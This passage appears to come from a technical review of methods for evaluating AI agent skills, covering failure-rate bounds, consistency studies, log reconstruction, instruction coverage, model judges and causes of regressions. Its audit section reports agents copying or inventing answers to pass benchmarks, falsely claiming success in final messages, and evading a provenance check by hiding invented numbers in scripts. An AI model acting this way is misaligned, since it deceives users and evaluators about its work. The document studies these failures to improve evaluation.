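| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of passing the next ten runs, at that bound |
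|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | less than 0.1% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 60% |
| 300 | 1% | 90% |

The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the results, not the most likely one. Still, five passes are weak evidence of reliability, and some of the 15 AgentLens points that passed every time may well fail occasionally. A single failure weakens the evidence further. With 19 passes in 20 runs, the upper bound is about 22%.

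The calculation assumes that the failure rate is the same in every run, that the runs are independent, and that the grader is right. Runs that share a faulty server or a saved answer are not independent. The bound no longer applies when the model, harness or skill changes.

The most common error is to misread what the bound covers. If all 300 runs are of one task, the 1% applies only to that task. If they are single runs of 300 tasks drawn at random from real requests, it applies to the average failure rate over such requests, and some kinds of request could still fail every time. If they are three runs each of 100 tasks, the safe bound rises to 3%, because the second and third runs add no information if each task either always fails or never does. If the evaluator chose the tasks by hand, the bound does not extend to other tasks, however many runs there are.

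Few teams can run a long task 300 times, so the number of runs should depend on the claim being tested. Five runs of each task are enough to find tasks that fail often, but far more are needed to show that an agent can do a task unattended a thousand times.

### Whether skills make agents more consistent

Written instructions seem likely to make an agent's work more uniform. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) is the study that addresses this most directly. It proposes that agents turn the procedures they repeat into scripts, which it calls habits. Weber and Taneja both work for the company Pheo and are testing their own proposal, so they have an interest in its success.

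Four models each turned 42 questions about a database into queries, three times per question. The questions covered 14 patterns, with three questions for each. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same query all three times, character for character, on 26 of the questions. GLM-4.6 did so on 13, and Kimi K2 Thinking and a Qwen3 model on 11 each. The paper bases its headline claim that agents disagree with themselves on 38% to 74% of repeated tasks on these results.

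The claim overstates the problem for most users, because two queries can differ in wording and return the same result. pass^3 was between 76% and 86%, so most questions with varying answers were still answered correctly every time. Claude's pass rate was 86.5% and its pass^3 was 85.7%, so it failed almost the same questions in each round. Claude resembled skill A far more than skill B, even though the wording of its answers varied on 16 of the 42 questions.

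Weber and Taneja propose an alternative in which a small model reads the question, picks a ready-made query and fills in values such as dates and names. If no query fits, it passes the question to a larger model. They tested the small model on 456 inputs (76 questions in each of six setups), running each input five times, for a total of 2,280 calls. For every input, the model chose the same query and values in all five runs.

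However, 51 of the 456 answers used wrong values. The largest source of error was date ranges. The query needed the first day of the next month, but the model supplied the last day of the current one. It made the same mistakes each time, so its output was perfectly consistent but only 89% correct. When Weber and Taneja had the model choose the query first and then fill in the values, accuracy rose to 95%.

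This supports Anthropic's argument that scripts make a workflow repeatable, and also the caveat that a model still has to give the script the right input. The comparison with the four larger models is not quite fair, since they answered different questions and had to reproduce a whole query rather than a choice of template and a few values. The questions were also highly regular. A first version, which recognised questions by fixed phrases, recognised none of 40 reworded ones. The model-based version accepted 39 of them and got one wrong. On questions written to be confusing, it accepted 50 and got 13 wrong. Answers to requests that it passes on to a larger model are no more consistent than before.

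More importantly, the study's setup takes most of the work away from the model, whereas a typical SKILL.md gives the model instructions and leaves the work to it. The study therefore doesn't test a skill in the usual sense. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues come closer to doing so in two experiments on written plans.

In the first experiment, an agent wrote a plan for a task and followed it in every run, with the temperature at zero. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% in ordinary runs to 18.8% for OpenCUA, but hardly changed for UI-TARS-1.5 (15.2% to 16.9%) or Qwen (22.2% to 21.9%). OpenCUA gained nearly as much from the zero temperature alone. The fixed plan therefore did little by itself, which is not surprising if it was no better than what the agent would have done anyway.

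In the second, they wrote the plans from the successes and failures of earlier runs, then refined them after another round. Many skills come about this way.

| Model | pass^3 without a plan | With a plan | With a refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |

The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude's plans were incomplete, because it often works through code whose effects the reviewing system could not see. Another possible explanation is that Claude had no new advice on the tasks where it lost a perfect record. The researchers gave no new feedback on tasks that had passed in every earlier run, and if those runs are the ones in the first column, only these tasks could lose a perfect record.

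These results are not yet evidence about skills, because each plan was for a single task and the agents repeated that task. The researchers also used the true grades to separate good runs from bad ones, which someone writing a skill for real work often can't do.

Benchmarks that test skills tend not to repeat runs. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 107 planning and scheduling problems and found that skills helped them produce more workable solutions to the hard ones without reliably raising the pass rate. But 13 of the 14 configurations in the main results had only one run per task. SkillsBench repeats its runs, so its records could provide a first estimate of pass^3 with and without skills.

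A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks at least five times with the skill and five times without it, then count how many tasks passed always, sometimes and never in each condition. To compare such results, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues apply the McNemar test to tasks that gained or lost a perfect record. They also apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of passes per task, which takes into account the size of each change. An improvement from one pass in five to three affects the Wilcoxon result but not the McNemar result.

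A skill can raise pass^k without making the agent more consistent. If it fixes a third of the tasks that always failed and leaves the rest alone, pass^3 rises, but the agent is as erratic as before on every task that it sometimes passed. If the skill raises every task's chance of passing from 60% to 80%, pass^3 also rises, from 0.22 to 0.51, and the agent does become more consistent. Counting the tasks that passed in all, some and none of the runs would show which had happened.

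## Checking from the trajectory what a pass or a failure shows

Even when an agent passes every run, the results don't show whether it followed the skill or calculated its answer. An evaluator can often tell from the trajectory, but logs can be incomplete, and most of the labels come from model judges, which make mistakes.

### Whether the agent used the skill

A program can count invocations by searching the trajectory for commands that read SKILL.md or tool calls that load the skill. It has to match the skill's whole name, or it will count activity in a folder called pdf-backup as use of the skill called pdf.

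Harnesses also log different things, which is a harder problem. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (Gao, 2026) divides a skill's run into eight stages: request, discovery, activation, instructions, resources, execution, output files and outcome. Gao tested how many of these stages a program could recover from the logs of three coding agents. Each agent ran a skill on six small sets of project files under seven conditions, for a total of 126 runs. In one condition, nothing was wrong. In four, Gao broke a particular stage, for example by removing a file that the skill needs. The other two left the outcome unverified or gave conflicting evidence about it.

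| Harness | Runs in which the program found the skill | Broken runs with a failure in the log | Normal runs with a failure in the log | Broken runs with the right stage identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| OpenCode | 42 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 24 |

Codex gave the expected response in all 42 runs, and its logs contained the path of the right SKILL.md file. The zero therefore reflects what the program could recognise in those logs and is not evidence that Codex worked without the skill. Qoder's logs contained something that looked like a failure even when nothing had gone wrong. The results apply to particular versions of the three harnesses and Gao's program, with one run per combination.

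Gao records a missing event as unknown unless there is independent reason to expect it in the log. An evaluator can apply this rule to the invocation rate. Suppose 60 of 100 runs show the agent opening the skill, 25 have complete logs in which it never does, and 15 have incomplete logs. The invocation rate is then between 60% and 75%. Dropping the 15 unclear runs gives 71%, which is right only if the agent opened the skill at the same rate in those runs as in the others.

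Testing the log reader before comparing harnesses is also worthwhile. If the evaluator forces the skill to load in 20 runs, the log reader should detect it in all 20, and it should detect nothing in 20 runs with no skill installed. Otherwise, a difference in invocation rates between two harnesses may only reflect differences in their logs.

A high invocation rate is weak evidence that a skill is good. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for having language models write skills, using 20 tasks with 100 variants in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the variants with each set of skills. It opened 84% of the skills written with a procedure based on Anthropic's skill-creator tool but passed only 27% of the variants. With skills that a model wrote in a single attempt, it opened 71% and passed 30%. With skills written by people, it opened 88% and passed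 74.5%.

### Whether the agent followed the instructions

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measures which of a skill's instructions come into play during a run and whether the agent follows them. It borrows the idea from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute.

A language model first rewrites each testable instruction in a skill as a constraint of the form "When [condition], the agent shall [behaviour]". For example, a spreadsheet skill's instruction to write Excel formulas instead of pasting in numbers calculated elsewhere might become "When adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use formulas". The model skips version numbers, authors' names and background remarks, since no run could obey or break them. People then review every constraint, delete any that can't be checked from a trajectory, merge duplicates and split those that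 contain two demands. The 202 skills in SkillsBench yielded 4,283 constraints, or about 21 per skill.

A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then receives one constraint and one trajectory and chooses between three labels:

- "Not covered" means that the condition never arose, for instance because the agent added no calculated values.
- "Pass" means that the condition arose and the agent did what the skill asks.
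- "Fail" means that the condition arose and the agent did something else or left the step out.

The agent's own statement that it complied doesn't count as evidence. Coverage is the share of constraints that came into play:

coverage = (passes + fails) ÷ all constraints

A failed constraint counts as covered because the run tested it. If a skill has 20 constraints and a run passes six, fails two and never reaches the other 12, coverage is 40% (8 of 20), and the agent followed 75% of the constraints that applied (6 of 8).

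Tan and colleagues labelled three runs of each SkillsBench task under each of five configurations. Some skills serve several tasks, so each round of 87 runs needed 5,298 labels, and the study needed nearly 80,000.

| Model | Harness | Tasks passed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 40.2% | 45.5% |
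| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 33.0% | 43.7% |

In an average run, more than half of the instructions never applied. Most SkillsBench skills belong to only one task, so no other task tests the rest of their instructions. SkillsBench can therefore show that a skill helped with a task while leaving much of the skill untested.

The pass rates in the table are 8 to 21 points below the with-skill rates that Li and colleagues published for the same configurations. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

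Successful runs covered more of the instructions than failed ones, by about 10 percentage points on average. The figures behind this comparison don't match the table, which gives Claude Opus 4.7 an overall coverage of only 38.7%. Coverage in failed runs ranges from 42.5% to 48.4% across the configurations, and coverage in successful runs is higher. An overall average can't be lower than both of its parts, so the two calculations must weight the tasks differently.

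Agents followed only slightly more of the applicable instructions in runs that passed (73.3%) than in runs that failed (69.5%), and Claude Opus 4.7 followed slightly more in runs that failed. Although some of the ignored instructions probably made no difference to the result, and the judge will have mislabelled others, a pass is poor evidence that the agent did what the skill says.

A "pass" label also doesn't show that the agent got the behaviour from the skill. The definition doesn't require the agent to have opened SKILL.md, and many agents would use Excel formulas anyway. An evaluator could measure the skill's effect by applying the same constraints to runs without it. If agents use formulas 70% of the time without the skill and 75% with it, the instruction adds little.

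Incomplete logs affect these labels too. Tan and colleagues label a constraint as failed if its condition arose and the trajectory shows no sign of the required behaviour, whereas Gao would often call this unknown. Tan and colleagues accept that their method may miss steps the agent took without leaving evidence. If a harness keeps sparse logs, a low compliance rate could be partly due to missing evidence.

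To check the labels, two people independently labelled 359 pairs of constraints and trajectories. For 352 pairs (98.1%), they agreed on whether the constraint was covered. The model judge agreed with the human labels for 318 (88.6%). When "pass" and "fail" counted as different labels, the two people agreed on 343 pairs (95.5%) and the judge matched the human labels on 294 (81.9%).

The judge therefore gave a different label in almost one case in five. Its mistakes may partly cancel out in an average, but the published agreement doesn't show whether they tend to raise or lower coverage. Coverage differs between configurations by at most 7 points, which is less than the judge's error rate on the same question. All 359 trajectories came from GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the judge's accuracy on logs from Claude Code and OpenHands is untested.

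Tan and colleagues then used the failed constraints to repair skills. For each failed task, a judge picked out the instructions the agent had broken that might have contributed to the failure. A model rewrote the skill to make those instructions more prominent, for example by turning them into a checklist or a mandatory step, but added no advice. The agent then attempted the task three more times. On average, 16.0% of these attempts passed, ranging from 7.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 30.7% for GPT-5.5.

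This experiment lacks a control, which would re-run the same failed tasks three times with the original skill. Tan and colleagues chose tasks that had failed in one run, and some of those would have passed on another attempt without any change to the skill. This effect can be large. Podivilov and colleagues repeated programming sessions five times, and by their counts, if one run failed, another run of the same test point, picked at random, would pass about 47% of the time with nothing changed. Their agent was unusually variable, but a 16% recovery rate could occur without any improvement in the skill. Running each edited skill three times makes the rate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

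### Comparing a run with a reference run

Zhong and colleagues compare each trajectory with a reference, which is the record of an agent that solved the task using skills written by people. A model judge, GPT-5-mini, extracts the key points from the task, the skills and the reference run. It then gives the new run separate scores out of 100 for the share of key points covered, for doing the steps in the right order, and for completeness, meaning that the agent reached a final result in the rounds allowed. The alignment score is the average of the three.

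| Skills | Key points | Order | Completeness | Alignment | Variants passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 66.1 | 82.8 | 70.2 | 10.2% |
| Written by people | 81.3 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 74.5% |

Agents without skills failed nine times out of ten but still scored 70 for alignment. This is partly because the completeness score gives credit for reaching a result, even a wrong one. But these agents also covered more than 60% of the key points. A run can go through most of the right steps and still fail because of one wrong number.

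In a task about counting objects in a video, for example, agents using human-written skills scored 100 for alignment but passed only 40% of the variants. The agents had to match pictures of the objects against video frames, and the result depended on the threshold for accepting a match. Skills that a model wrote in one attempt didn't specify this threshold, and agents using them passed 20%. After several rounds of advice from a teacher model, the generated skills specified a threshold of 0.9, and the pass rate rose to 53%. Agents using the two sets of generated skills had almost the same alignment scores (88.4 and 88.6).

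The opposite error occurs when an agent solves the task in its own way. On a task about tuning a clustering program, agents with human-written skills passed every variant, yet their alignment score was only 74. Either the judge missed steps the agents took, or the reference contained steps that a correct solution doesn't need.

When the reference is a single run, the key points are likely to include unnecessary steps. The agent may have happened to inspect a file twice, or chosen one of two equally good libraries, and the judge may treat this as a key point. Several successful runs with different methods would help, because a step or an order that appears in only one of them can't be essential.

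Tan and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their constraints come from the skill's text. But their method can also mark down good work. One of their constraints requires the agent to use a particular script, analysis.py, to find which funds hold the most of a stock. An agent that writes its own correct script breaks the instruction but still does the job. Whether this matters depends on why the instruction exists. The agent did something wrong if a company has checked analysis.py and wants every figure to come from it, but not if the skill's author only wanted to save time. Before they look at the results, evaluators should decide for each instruction whether breaking it counts as a failure.

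### Problems in runs that passed

Some bad behaviour breaks no instruction in the skill. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, looked for such behaviour in 31,264 runs by OpenClaw, an agent that they ran with six open-weight models on tasks from a benchmark of tool use. Of the 31,135 runs that passed, they labelled 2,904 (9.3%) as anomalous. They distinguish five kinds of anomaly:

- The agent sees that it lacks an ability it needs, or gets errors that suggest this, but takes on more anyway.
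- It writes or commits to something while an important question is still open.
- It commits firmly to a conclusion on weak evidence.
- It writes to an outside file or system before checking enough.
- It ignores an error and goes on to riskier actions.

An agent with a PDF skill might find two possible dates of birth for a customer, pick one without checking and happen to be right. A grader that inspects only the final file would pass the form and miss the guess, but guessing again could put a wrong date in another customer's form.

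The 9.3% figure describes these runs, not agents in general. The runs passed 99.6% of the time, so the tasks must have been easy or the success check lenient, and anomalies may be more common in harder work. The labels also come mainly from a language model. Liu and colleagues had two people label 300 runs, and the model's labels matched the final human labels in 280 (93.3%). But only 25 of the 300 runs were anomalous, so labeling every run normal would have matched 275. The two people agreed with each other on 278 runs but found it hard to agree on which were anomalous, so a small difference between two skills' low anomaly rates should carry little weight.

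### Whether the agent earned the pass

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examine whether the passes a benchmark has already recorded should be believed. They developed four checks and applied them to five models on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by programs. The checks apply to agents in general, and the study doesn't compare runs with and without skills, so how well the checks work on skill evaluations is still unknown.

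The first check re-runs the benchmark's grader on the files the agent left behind. Between 2 and 9 recorded passes per model failed on the re-run, and one or two recorded failures per model passed. Five re-runs on the same files always gave the same verdict, so the grader is consistent. Perhaps the saved files or the software around the grader differed from the originals, in which case the first verdict could have been right. Re-running also can't reveal a mistake in the grader. For example, the spreadsheet grader that rejected Tank and Nama's correct formulas would have rejected them again.

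The next check traces where the answer came from. A program uses the reference answer, which the agent never saw, to find the values in the agent's answer that earned credit. It then searches for each value in the output of commands the agent ran, the files it read, the prompt and the text it typed. A value that a script computed counts as real work. If the source is still unclear, GPT-5.5 votes three times on whether the agent made up or copied the value, and the run fails the check only if at least two votes find that it did. A value also passes if the task allowed a direct answer.

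Of 97 tasks whose graders could run again, Claude Opus 5 failed this check on 10.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 50.5%. Sediqin and colleagues inspected all 49 flagged runs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and upheld every flag. To see what the check misses, they planted reference answers in runs that it had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 answers with no source but only 2 of 45 that the agent's code had written to the file. An agent can therefore escape the check by putting an invented number in a script. A flag shows only that the trajectory contains no calculation that could have produced the value, not that the agent meant to cheat.

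This check could also help detect skills that leak solutions, though the study doesn't explore that use. If an answer appears word for word in SKILL.md and nowhere else in the run, the skill has probably leaked it. An evaluator would need to add the skill's files as a separate source, because they can also supply legitimate constants, such as a tax rate.

Sediqin and colleagues also compare the agent's final message with what happened. They check claims of success against the re-graded result rather than the recorded score, which may be wrong. Claude Opus 5 made false claims of success on 17 of the 97 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. About half of Sonnet's were exaggerations with no concrete defect behind them, and these don't count against a pass. False claims matter for delegation because a user often has only the final message to judge the work by.

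Finally, they run the task five more times and check whether the score stays in the same band (pass, partial credit or fail). On the 50 tasks that all five models repeated, the share that changed band ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A recorded pass counts as trusted only if it clears every check. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 recorded passes did (22.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.0% to 32.6%). Sediqin and colleagues repeated the study on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, using public leaderboard runs from five models, and 76 of 180 recorded passes cleared all four checks (42.2%).

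| Check | Passes that failed it, Agents' Last Exam (of 84) | Passes that failed it, Terminal-Bench (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the grader | 34 | 24 |
| Tracing the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Comparing claim and outcome | 7 | 12 |
| Repeating the run | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 | 76 |

Many passes failed more than one check, so the columns add up to more than the totals. Invented or copied answers were less common on Terminal-Bench, probably because many of its tasks require working code and there are few values to copy. Instability was the main problem there.

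On Agents' Last Exam, a pass that couldn't be checked counts as failing the check, so the 77% of passes that didn't clear every check were not necessarily all undeserved. Passes that couldn't be checked make up 11 of the 34 failures when re-running the grader and 9 of the 31 when tracing the answer. If passes whose graders can't run again are left out, 19 of 74 (25.7%) cleared every check.

The repeat test is also strict. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task, five new runs will all pass only 59% of the time, so a legitimate pass will often fail the check. Such a failure is a good reason not to rely on the agent for that task, but it isn't evidence against the work in the recorded run. The test's results are unstable too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated 87 tasks, 25% changed band. In a second set of repeats, on 50 of the same tasks, 46% changed band.

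The test can also accept a bad pass, because it requires only that the five new runs agree with each other. One of the 19 trusted passes was a Gemini 3.6 Flash run with a perfect score, but all five repeats scored zero. A better rule would also require the repeats to agree with the recorded pass.

One case shows why a single check isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a task about annotating genetic variants, and the result was still a pass after re-grading and after comparison with the agent's final message. But the agent had copied the answer from the prompt, and the task required computing it. Two of the five repeats then scored zero.

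An evaluator using these checks on a skill would have to apply them to the runs both with and without it. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks without a skill and 65 with it, and 10 passes in each group turn out to be unearned. The lift is 15 points whether or not those passes are removed. If the evaluator audits only the runs with the skill, the measured lift falls to 5 points, and the skill looks much less useful than it is. Tank and Nama's re-grading had the same weakness in the other direction.

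### How far to rely on a model judge

All of these methods except Gao's basic log reader depend on a model judge at some point. The judges do best on narrow questions with clear evidence. When Sediqin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether a false claim had a concrete defect behind it, its answers on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs closely matched the human consensus, with an F1 score of 0.97. F1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases the judge catches.

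Broad questions, such as whether a run was anomalous, are harder to answer. In an OpenClawBench test, GPT-5.4 classified 2,646 runs without training on the labels. It flagged 41.6% of them as anomalous, although only 14.8% had an anomaly label. It caught 81% of the labelled anomalies, but only 29% of its flags matched the labels. A small Gemma model that Liu and colleagues trained on similar labels caught the same share of anomalies, and 66% of its flags matched. Part of that advantage may come from learning patterns specific to the model that produced the labels.

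Better instructions also help. Giving the judges a guide to the five kinds of anomaly raised GPT-5.4's F1 score against the human labels from 0.29 to 0.56, and MiniMax-M3's from 0.30 to 0.70. Because a change in the prompt can make this much difference, an agreement rate applies only to the judge and instructions used to measure it.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

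κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| Question | Who is compared | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the instruction come into play? (Tan and colleagues) | Two people | 98.1% | 0.96 |
| Did the instruction come into play? (Tan and colleagues) | Judge and people | 88.6% | 0.77 |
| Not covered, pass or fail? (Tan and colleagues) | Two people | 95.5% | 0.92 |
| Not covered, pass or fail? (Tan and colleagues) | Judge and people | 81.9% | 0.70 |
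| Was the run anomalous? (OpenClawBench) | Two people | 92.7% | 0.62 |

Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement on whether an instruction came into play, so 88.6% is far above chance. Chance would produce about 81% agreement on anomalies, so 92.7% gives a much lower kappa. If people can't agree on a label, a judge that matches one of them is not necessarily right.

Taking three votes from the same model removes some of its random variation, but if the model misunderstands a trajectory, it may do so all three times. Sediqin and colleagues also used a model to classify the grader's checks by importance. Its three votes were unanimous for 94% of 1,078 checks, which shows that it was consistent, but the team hadn't yet compared its labels with human ones.

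A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Gao asked a Qwen model to diagnose the 126 runs with the help of a rule-based program that already had the right answers. The model gave the right diagnosis in 125 cases, but the log entries it cited supported the diagnosis in only 89. When it worked from the raw logs alone, it reported a failure in all 18 runs where nothing had gone wrong. It made no such mistake when Gao's program had sorted the logs into stages. An evaluator should therefore have the judge cite the entries it relies on, and have people read those entries in a sample of cases.

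That sample should include runs that the judge didn't flag. Checking only the flagged runs shows how many flags are right but not how many problems the judge missed. With both figures, the evaluator can correct the overall rate. If the judge flags a share s of real anomalies and a share f of normal runs, then

true rate = (share of runs flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

As a judge, GPT-5.4 flagged 81% of the labelled anomalies in OpenClawBench and about 35% of the normal runs. It flagged 41.6% of all runs, and correcting for these error rates gives a true anomaly rate of about 15%, in line with the labels. The correction doesn't identify which flagged runs are real anomalies, and it fails if the judge makes more mistakes on runs with a skill than on runs without one. To compare the two conditions, an evaluator needs a hand-labelled sample from each.

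## Finding out why a skill fails or does harm

When an agent passes a task without a skill and fails it with the skill, the evaluator still doesn't know what to change. The cause could be an instruction in the skill, a word in its description, or chance. Tank and Nama looked for causes by comparing the two trajectories behind each regression. With the repeated runs that their study lacked, the procedure is:

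1. Run the task several more times with the skill and without it, to check that the agent really does worse with the skill.
2. Note whether the agent opened the skill in each run.
3. Find the first difference that affects the answer. Agents phrase their messages differently every time, so look for a different file, table, figure, method or final check.
4. See whether the same difference recurs in the other runs.
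5. Remove or rewrite the suspected instruction, leave the rest of the skill alone, and run the task again.

Only the last step tests the suspected cause directly, and Tank and Nama stopped before it. For the fourth step, they checked whether the same task changed in the same way with their other skill libraries.

### Three possible causes of a regression

A skill can affect what an agent does even if the agent never opens it, because the skill's description stays in the context. Tank and Nama call this osmosis. One spreadsheet task asked for "the number of the last day" in a list of dates that ended on 10 January 2024. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote 10, the expected answer. With each of the three skill libraries, it wrote 45301, Excel's internal serial number for that date. It opened no skill in any of these runs, but it reasoned about serial numbers and number formats, and one skill's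 description mentioned Excel number formats.

Tank and Nama compared all three matching failures with a single no-skill run, so the skills may not have caused them. If the agent chose the wrong reading three times in four, whatever was in its context, one right answer without skills and three wrong ones with them would occur about 11% of the time (1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4). The wrong answers being identical adds little evidence, because the instruction has only two plausible readings. A few more runs without skills would show whether 10 was the agent's usual answer.

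A skill's procedure can also lead the agent to misread its inputs, which Tank and Nama call grounding displacement. One question asked for the difference in US public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 read $549 million and $407 million and correctly answered 142. With the Anthropic library, it opened one skill for finding figures and another for arithmetic, read 949 instead of 549, and answered 542. It subtracted correctly both times. Tank and Nama think the skill for finding figures sent the agent to the wrong one. But 949 and 549 differ by one digit, so the agent may have misread the right entry. An evaluator could check which table the agent opened to tell which happened.

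Finally, a procedure may replace a check that the agent would otherwise have made on its answer (verification displacement). One question asked for an absolute percentage change, which can't be negative. The agent answered 4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them. Rereading the question would have revealed the error, but the agent without skills may have got the sign right without checking anything. Tank and Nama classed this case as an input error and found no regression that came from a lost check alone, so this is the least well supported of their three mechanisms.

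### How much the classification shows

One of the two researchers classified all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions.

| Cause | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened a skill and misread the inputs | 23 | 34 | 2 | 59 |
| Description alone | 5 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Misread inputs and a lost check | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other or unclear | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

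Input errors account for 73% of the regressions, but this doesn't show that skills caused them. Tank and Nama say that the hard part of these questions is usually finding the right table and definition, not the arithmetic. Most failures that happen by chance would therefore be input errors too. Classifying the apparent regressions between two sets of runs without skills would measure that share. Tank and Nama ran each condition once and describe their labels as observational. When Guo and colleagues re-ran 12 apparent regressions in their own study, only half held up.

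The labels also depend on how often each model opens skills. GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill file on at least 99% of the Treasury questions, so hardly any of its regressions could count as an effect of the description alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened one on 34% to 45% of them, and most of its regressions are in that category. If a skill's description misleads an agent and the agent then opens the skill, the regression is counted as an effect of the skill's instructions.

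The spreadsheet regressions were harder to explain. Tank and Nama attributed 70 of the 243 to descriptions and left 95 unexplained. They also found that descriptions may help, since MiniMax-M2.7 gained 62 spreadsheet tasks with the Anthropic library and opened no skill on 52 of them. Tank and Nama recommend comparing three conditions: no library, descriptions only, and complete skills. This would measure the effect of descriptions directly, provided the evaluator repeats the runs.

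Skills can also fail by leaving a problem unsolved. Depending on the model, 13 to 24 of the 94 Treasury questions failed both without skills and with each of the three libraries. The correct answer to one question about 1982 was 261, but the agent averaged the wrong monthly figures every time and answered roughly 67,200. Tank and Nama argue that these persistent failures come from misread inputs rather than a wrong method, because nearly all the runs produced a number. That reasoning is weak, since a wrong method can also produce a number.

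### Procedures that are too heavy or hard to debug

Li and colleagues compared trajectories for SkillsBench tasks on which the pass rate fell with skills, and found three recurring problems.

| Problem | Tasks, with change in pass rate (points) | Advice to skill authors |
|---|---|---|
| The skill prescribes a heavy procedure where a simpler one would do | Adaptive cruise control (−5.6), predictive control (−5.6), camera motion (−1.9) | Mark optional steps and give a quick route |
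| A general recipe displaces the agent's own better approach | Exam scheduling (−7.4), economic correlation (−5.6), Python-to-Scala translation (−1.9) | State when the skill doesn't apply |
| The skill points to a solver or framework that the agent can't debug | Network intrusion rules (−7.4), Mars cloud clustering (−5.6), Erlang security fix (−3.7) | Include checks and a fallback |

These are plausible ways for a skill to do harm, but the drops are only one to four fewer passes in 54 runs. If every run had an even chance of passing, the difference between two sets of 54 runs would have a standard error of 9.6 points, which is larger than any drop in the table. The standard error is smaller if some configurations nearly always pass or fail, but some of the drops may still be due to chance, so some of these explanations may describe harm that didn't happen.

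Prescribing a specialised method can help. In the flood-risk task, the skill names a particular statistical distribution, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% without the skill to 68.5% with it. Agents almost never passed unaided, so there was no good approach to displace. A skill author can check for the risk of displacing one by measuring the no-skill pass rate first. The more often agents already pass, the stronger the reason to let them choose the method.

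### Long skills and many skills

Li and colleagues also grouped tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files.

| Length | Lift (points) | Share of possible improvement | Pass rate, without → with skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | 30% | 37.6% → 56.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | 27% | 19.8% → 41.2% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | 24% | 39.3% → 53.8% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | 1% | 39.3% → 40.0% | 5 |

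These are still comparisons between different tasks. The "standard" tasks were much harder without skills, which left more room for improvement. The compact group achieved the largest share of its possible improvement. In the longest group, a 50-point improvement on a single task would have added 10 points to the average.

The number of skills is slightly better evidence. Tasks with four or more skills had about half the lift of the others. Agents without skills passed 32% to 35% of the time regardless of the number of skills, so the tasks with many skills were not harder to begin with. They may still have combined several kinds of work, which would make any set of instructions less effective.

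### Skills made from successful and failed runs

*Demystifying Agent Skills* examines what changes when an agent gets help from earlier runs of a task. It compares three conditions: no earlier experience, cleaned-up records of five earlier runs (which the paper calls workflow memory), and a single SKILL.md that a language model wrote from the same five records.

For 88 tasks and six mixtures of successful and failed source runs, a model judge compared one run from each condition, making 528 sets of three. Agents passed 59.1% of the time with no experience, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with a skill. The 2.8-point advantage of skills over no experience could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 8.0). The judge also gave every run one of 12 labels. These are the main kinds of failure, as a share of all runs in each condition:

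| Judge's label | No experience | Records of runs | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or setup failure | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Agent never tested its work by running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Ran out of time or budget | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Agent misapplied or ignored the skill | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

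The paper concludes that skills prevent routine mistakes but introduce a new kind of failure, in which the agent follows the skill too rigidly or ignores it. Part of this shift may come from the labeling. Each run gets only one label, and only runs with a skill can be labeled as misapplying one. If an agent with a skill writes the wrong format, the judge can label the failure a misapplied skill instead of a format error, which makes format errors look rarer.

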